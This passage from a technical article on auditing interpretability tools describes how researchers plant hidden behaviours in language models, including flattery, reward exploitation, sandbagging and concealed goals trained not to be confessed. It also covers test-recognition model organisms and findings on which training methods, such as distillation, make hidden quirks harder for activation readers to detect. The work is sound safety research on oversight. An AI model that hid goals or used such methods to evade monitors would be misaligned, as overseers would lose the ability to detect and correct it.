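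Another control gives an ordinary language model the target's input text instead of its activations. If that model does as well as the tool, as Li and colleagues found on a common benchmark, the test can't show that the tool reads anything beyond the text. A stricter version keeps the text the same and changes the target. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies natural language autoencoders, without retraining, to fine-tuned copies of their targets that hide different words. The copies receive the same message, so a tool that only recovered this message would describe them all the same way. This comparison works only for activations from before the reply begins, because the replies contain hints about the hidden word.

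A third control is to run the tool on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it didn't correct for the number of regions tested. Interpretability methods can produce similar errors. In a language model with random weights, a simple probe classified film reviews as positive or negative better than chance.

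Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this control on sparse autoencoders and automated labels. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored the labels by fuzzing, the test with marked words. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Scores fell nearly to chance when every word received a new random vector each time it appeared, so the test could detect a complete lack of structure.

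The labels for the random networks may have been correct. A random network still passes on information about which word it received, so "activates on the word 'the'" can accurately describe one of its features. Features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few words at every depth, while those in trained networks became more varied in later layers. Since a label can be accurate without reflecting anything the model learned, the score to report is the difference between the trained and random networks' scores.

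In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the target. Autoencoders whose feature directions or activation patterns stayed at or near random values scored 0.87 on how well labels described their features, and fully trained ones scored 0.90. On artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variation in the data.

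A random-network control is harder to interpret when the tool reads activations. An activation oracle isn't trained on activations from random networks, so nonsense answers would prove little. A fluent, specific answer would show that the oracle produces content even when there is nothing to read. For a planted property, a more realistic control is a copy of the target model that is fine-tuned in the same way but on harmless data.

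### Held-out families and sizes

Models in one family often share training data, and their important attention heads can be in the same positions. A random split of models into training and test sets therefore puts closely related models in both. A better test leaves one whole family at a time out of training, along with the largest size in every family. The auditor should also keep the test models private, as TrojAI's organisers did.

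Auditors should plot the results against model size, because an average can hide a trend. Heap and colleagues found that the gap between trained and random networks was clear in the smallest models and much narrower in the largest. Someone who checked the labels only on small models would have trusted them too much on larger ones.

The direction of the trend can also differ between families. The oracles in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* named the hidden word at these rates when they answered freely:

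| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 41% (8 billion parameters) | 23% (27 billion) |
| Gemma | 22% (9 billion) | 43% (27 billion) |

The average of 32% describes none of these models well. The larger models also belong to later generations, and their oracles came from different developers, so size may not explain the changes. Szablewski and colleagues found that switching from one small base model to another could change which training methods hid a quirk best. They advise against assuming that a technique tested on one base model will work on others.

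Every setting has to be fixed before the test. For three of the four oracles, the researchers chose the layer that gave the highest accuracy on the known secret words. This choice mattered a lot for the larger Qwen model, where one comparison gave 41% accuracy three-quarters of the way through the model and 6% halfway through. Nobody could choose a layer this way for a real suspect model, so the scores are probably too high. For a shared reader such as *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, training the new target's adapter is also part of the test and must not use labels for the property in question.

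This step can't show what happens above the largest labelled model. It also provides fewer independent tests than it seems to, since ten models from one family may all succeed or fail for the same reason.

### Properties planted in the target

A more direct test is to plant a known property in the large model itself. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and other teams try to discover what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier games. In one, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective of exploiting its reward system. In the other, teams that could only talk to the models couldn't tell which ones were deliberately underperforming. People can't replay a game once they know the answer, so AuditBench uses an AI agent as the investigator.

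AuditBench has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russian interests. To plant each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on example conversations and others on documents describing it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool and could make ten guesses per run.

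The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58% without looking inside the model. It used another language model to write many varied openings and let the target continue them as plain text. Tools that read or changed activations helped most on models that were trained on documents and had the weaker protection against confessing, raising average success from 40% to 47%. With the stronger protection, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

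Activation oracles did very well on some behaviours. In one set of models, the agent detected hidden opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 14 with an oracle. But two of the prompting tools reached 15, so this result doesn't show that reading activations was necessary.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can produce good evidence without improving the investigation. For a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found features about the format of programming competitions, but the agents then asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. An audit should therefore measure what investigators conclude with and without the tool, as well as whether the tool's output contains a clue. It should also include models with no hidden behaviour, to measure how often the tool leads to false positives. AuditBench can't measure this because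 all its targets have a hidden behaviour.

### Does the model know it is being tested?

AuditBench behaviours are lasting traits, but a model may recognise one prompt as a test and not the next, so a tool that detects this recognition has to be right about each prompt. In November 2026, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* provided labels for this case. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to put § in its reply whenever it took a prompt for a test. They also removed most mentions of tests from its reasoning.

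The symbol appeared in nearly every reply to a standard knowledge exam and in 15% of replies to ordinary user messages. When the system prompt stated that the model was not being evaluated, the rate fell below 1% in all 14 datasets tested this way. This is good evidence that the symbol reflects how the model represents its situation, although it appeared mainly with exam-like questions and hardly ever in tests that involved using tools.

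The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They built every tool on the original model, so none had learned what the symbol meant. The scores below are median AUCs across four benchmarks.

| Method | Median AUC |
|---|---|
| Jacobian lens (translates an activation into scores for words), best of 22 versions | 0.72 |
| Linear probe, best of 10 | 0.66 |
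| Activation oracle, best of 18 versions | 0.63 |
| Original model without oracle training, best of 18 versions | 0.58 |

Oracle training therefore added only about 0.05. The oracle scored 0.56 on ordinary user messages and 0.52 on one of the sets built to study test recognition. Even these scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best version of each method after seeing the labels.

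A tool could also score well on one benchmark just by recognising the first word of each prompt, which was always "Answer" or "Make" and by itself predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.97. The study covers a single organism, but the oracle's poor result is still discouraging because the model relied on conspicuous cues that should have made its state fairly easy to detect.

### Planted properties may be easier to find

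Many model organisms contain traces that a natural property might not leave. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 organisms with the models they were fine-tuned from. They ran each pair on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. Translating this difference into words often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. Adding it to the organism's activations produced text like the fine-tuning data.

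An AI agent with these clues identified at least the broad subject for 91% of the organisms after at most five exchanges with the models. An agent without the clues did so for 39%, with up to 50 exchanges. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no such traces. Narrow training probably leaves them because all the examples share a subject, so a model can predict them better by always favouring that subject.

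It isn't clear how to remove this advantage. Minder and colleagues found that adding one unrelated example for every ten relevant ones greatly weakened the traces. But when Szablewski and colleagues mixed relevant and unrelated examples in equal parts, activation oracles did substantially worse in two of eight comparisons, better in two and about the same in four.

Distillation had a larger effect. Szablewski and colleagues had an organism write ordinary replies, then trained a different base model on them until it showed the quirk about as often as the organism did. Oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained organisms and 16.3% of the time in the distilled ones. The rate was 5.6% for models distilled from organisms that had learned from pairs of better and worse answers. All the models had about 1 billion parameters, so these effect sizes may not carry over to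 larger models.

Planted properties can also be unrealistically hard to find. *How to train your model organism* re-examined 19 of these organisms using the logit lens, a method that treats an activation as a prediction of the next word. Organisms that kept more of their general abilities were easier to read, with a correlation of 0.76 between readability and scores on a general knowledge test. Damage from fine-tuning can therefore make a tool look worse than it is.

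An auditor should plant each property in several ways, including distillation, and check that the resulting models still work as well as the original. The tool's lowest score across these methods is a more cautious guide than its average. It could still score lower on natural properties, because nobody knows which planting method resembles them most.

### Predictions about interventions

An auditor can also use a tool's output to predict how changing the target model will affect its behaviour, even when nobody has planted anything in the model for the tool to find. If the tool's output indicates that a certain direction in the activations makes the model favour a subject, removing that direction should weaken the preference.

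Minder and colleagues tested their traces this way. They kept the fine-tuned model's activation except along the suspected direction, where they substituted the original model's value:

$$\tilde h = P\,h_{\text{original}} + (I-P)\,h_{\text{tuned}}$$

Here $P$ keeps only the part of an activation that lies along the direction. The change made all three tested models worse at predicting the fine-tuning data and two of them better at predicting unrelated text. The improvement would be expected if the direction is a constant bias towards one subject.

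As a baseline, Minder and colleagues used differences between pairs of the model's own activations. A completely random direction would be too weak a baseline, because the model may hardly use it. The activation differences generally had little effect, though in one model they disrupted predictions enough to make the result on unrelated text unclear.

Changing a model's behaviour by intervening on a direction doesn't prove that a tool can use the same direction for detection. The evaluation-awareness study computed a direction from prompts that described either a test or real use. Pushing the activations along it raised the rate of the § symbol on a set of harmful requests from 5% to 41%, and pushing the other way lowered it to 0.2%. But when the same direction was used to detect which prompts the model took for tests, its median AUC was 0.49, about chance.

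The result of an intervention can also fit more than one explanation. If a network has backups, like the name-copying heads in GPT-2 small, disabling one mechanism may change nothing even if the tool described it correctly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that several incompatible explanations may all pass the test. In the study by Korznikov and colleagues, autoencoders with random parts scored 0.73 on a test of editing facts in the target, and fully trained ones scored 0.72. The auditor should therefore repeat each intervention with either a false statement from the same tool or a randomised version of the tool, and count only the difference in results.

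### Confidence and abstention

A tool that is often wrong can still be useful if it shows which answers to trust. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* tested five ways to measure an oracle's confidence, with 6,000 samples per method and oracle. If a method is well calibrated, answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and AUC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The ranges span the results for the four oracles.

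| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Probability of the answer's own words | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Scoring each of the 20 possible words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

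Asking the oracle to rate its confidence as a number was useless. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, although it was right on only 22% of samples. Scoring a list of possible words worked much better, and the more confident half of the answers were right at least 90% of the time. But the list has to include the right word, and someone looking for an unknown goal won't have such a list. For them, agreement among repeated answers is the best of these options, since it needs neither a list nor labels.

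An oracle that is right 22% of the time can achieve low calibration error by always reporting 22% confidence. An auditor who wants the tool to abstain on doubtful cases therefore also needs a high AUC, which means the tool usually gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The auditor can then set a confidence threshold and report both how often the tool answers and how often those answers are right.

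Conformal prediction offers a more formal guarantee. Suppose an auditor has 99 cases with known answers. For each case, the tool scores how badly each possible answer fits, and the auditor records the right answer's score. The 90th lowest of these scores becomes the cut-off. On a new case, the tool returns every answer scoring at or below the cut-off. The list will contain the right answer at least 90% of the time, even if the tool is poor, because a poor tool returns longer lists.

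The guarantee depends on the 100 cases being exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new case's right answer is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90 scores. If the 99 cases come from small models and the new one comes from a large model, the new case's right answer may tend to fit worse and so score higher. If half of the large model's right answers score above the cut-off, the lists will contain the right answer only half the time.

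Recalibrating on properties planted in the large model fixes this only for other properties planted in the same way. The 90% is also an average over all cases, so if 5% of the cases are about hidden goals, the tool could miss every one of them and still meet the guarantee.

### What 30 successes out of 30 can show

Suppose a tool finds all 30 properties that an auditor planted. If its true miss rate is $m$ and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-m)^{30}$. The highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence makes that chance 5%:

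$$(1-m)^{30} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 9.5\%$$

So a perfect score is compatible with missing nearly one property in ten. With one miss in 30, the limit rises to about 15%.

| Properties found, with no misses | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

These limits apply only to properties like the planted ones, and repeated tests of one property don't count as new cases. The 6,000 samples in the secret-word study came from 20 words, and the oracles' accuracy varied about tenfold from word to word. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviours. If a tool's success depended only on the behaviour, a tool that found all 14 could still plausibly miss 19% of behaviours like them.

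### A worked audit

In this hypothetical example, developers have trained a tool on activations from four families of models with up to 3 billion parameters. The tool answers the question "What goal, if any, does this model hide from its users?" The developers want to use it on a 70-billion-parameter model from a fifth family, with an adapter fitted on ordinary text. All the numbers below are invented.

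The auditors first set the layer, the question and the alarm threshold. On 3-billion-parameter models from families left out of its training, the tool correctly identifies the planted goal 60% of the time. It scores 5% without activations, and a language model given only the text scores 20%, so most of the tool's success depends on the activations. If the text-only score had been 58%, the audit could have stopped at this step because the activations would have added almost nothing.

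Next, the auditors plot the error rate on left-out families against model size. It is 34% at 1 billion parameters, 40% at 3 billion, 47% at 8 billion and 55% at 24 billion. The average of 44% is misleading because the error rate rises by a little more each time the model roughly triples in size. If this continues, about 64% of the answers will be wrong at 70 billion.

They then plant 30 different goals in separate copies of the 70-billion-parameter model, 10 by each of three methods, and fine-tune 30 clean copies on harmless data. The reader finds 8 of the 10 goals planted with documents, 3 of the 10 planted with example conversations and 1 of the 10 planted by distillation. It also reports a hidden goal in 3 of the 30 clean copies. An investigator agent finds 9 of the 30 goals by chat alone and 15 with the reader's help, including the same 9.

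For each of the 12 goals the reader found, the auditors remove the direction that most affects the reader's answer from the target's activations. This weakens the planted behaviour in 10 cases, compared with 1 when they remove a comparison direction. Finally, they sample 20 answers from the reader for each of the 30 copies with a planted goal. For 11 copies, at least 16 of the 20 answers agree, and the agreed answer is right for 9 of those 11.

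| Use | Results that would justify it | The imagined reader |
|---|---|---|
| Generating hypotheses | It passes the controls, and investigators find more planted goals in the 70-billion-parameter model with it than without it | Justified |
| Screening | It catches most goals planted by every method, rarely accuses clean copies, and adds to what cheaper tests find | Not justified |
| A safety claim | It finds hundreds of varied planted goals without a miss, and also natural ones that people discover independently | Far from justified |

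The reader is worth using to generate hypotheses. With the reader, the agent gained six goals and lost none, which would happen by chance only about 1.6% of the time if the reader were as likely to hurt as to help. Investigators lose time on wrong suggestions, but they check every suggestion before relying on it.

The reader misses too many hidden goals to be used for screening many fine-tuned versions of the model, especially after distillation. It also raised three false alarms in 30 clean copies, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 24%. If hidden goals are rare, most alarms would be false even at a much lower rate. A reasonable standard might be to find at least 16 of 20 goals for each planting method and raise no more than 2 false alarms in 300 clean copies. Versions that raised no alarm would still need the usual tests.

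A safety claim relies on the reader reporting no hidden goal, so the reader's miss rate matters most. If the reader found all of 299 independent planted goals, that would support the narrow claim that it misses at most 1% of goals like these in this model. To claim that the model has no hidden goal of any kind, the auditors would also need evidence about goals that nobody planted. They could save the reader's answers about many large models and compare them with any unplanted goals that investigators later confirm by other means. They would need hundreds of confirmed cases to support an equally low miss rate.
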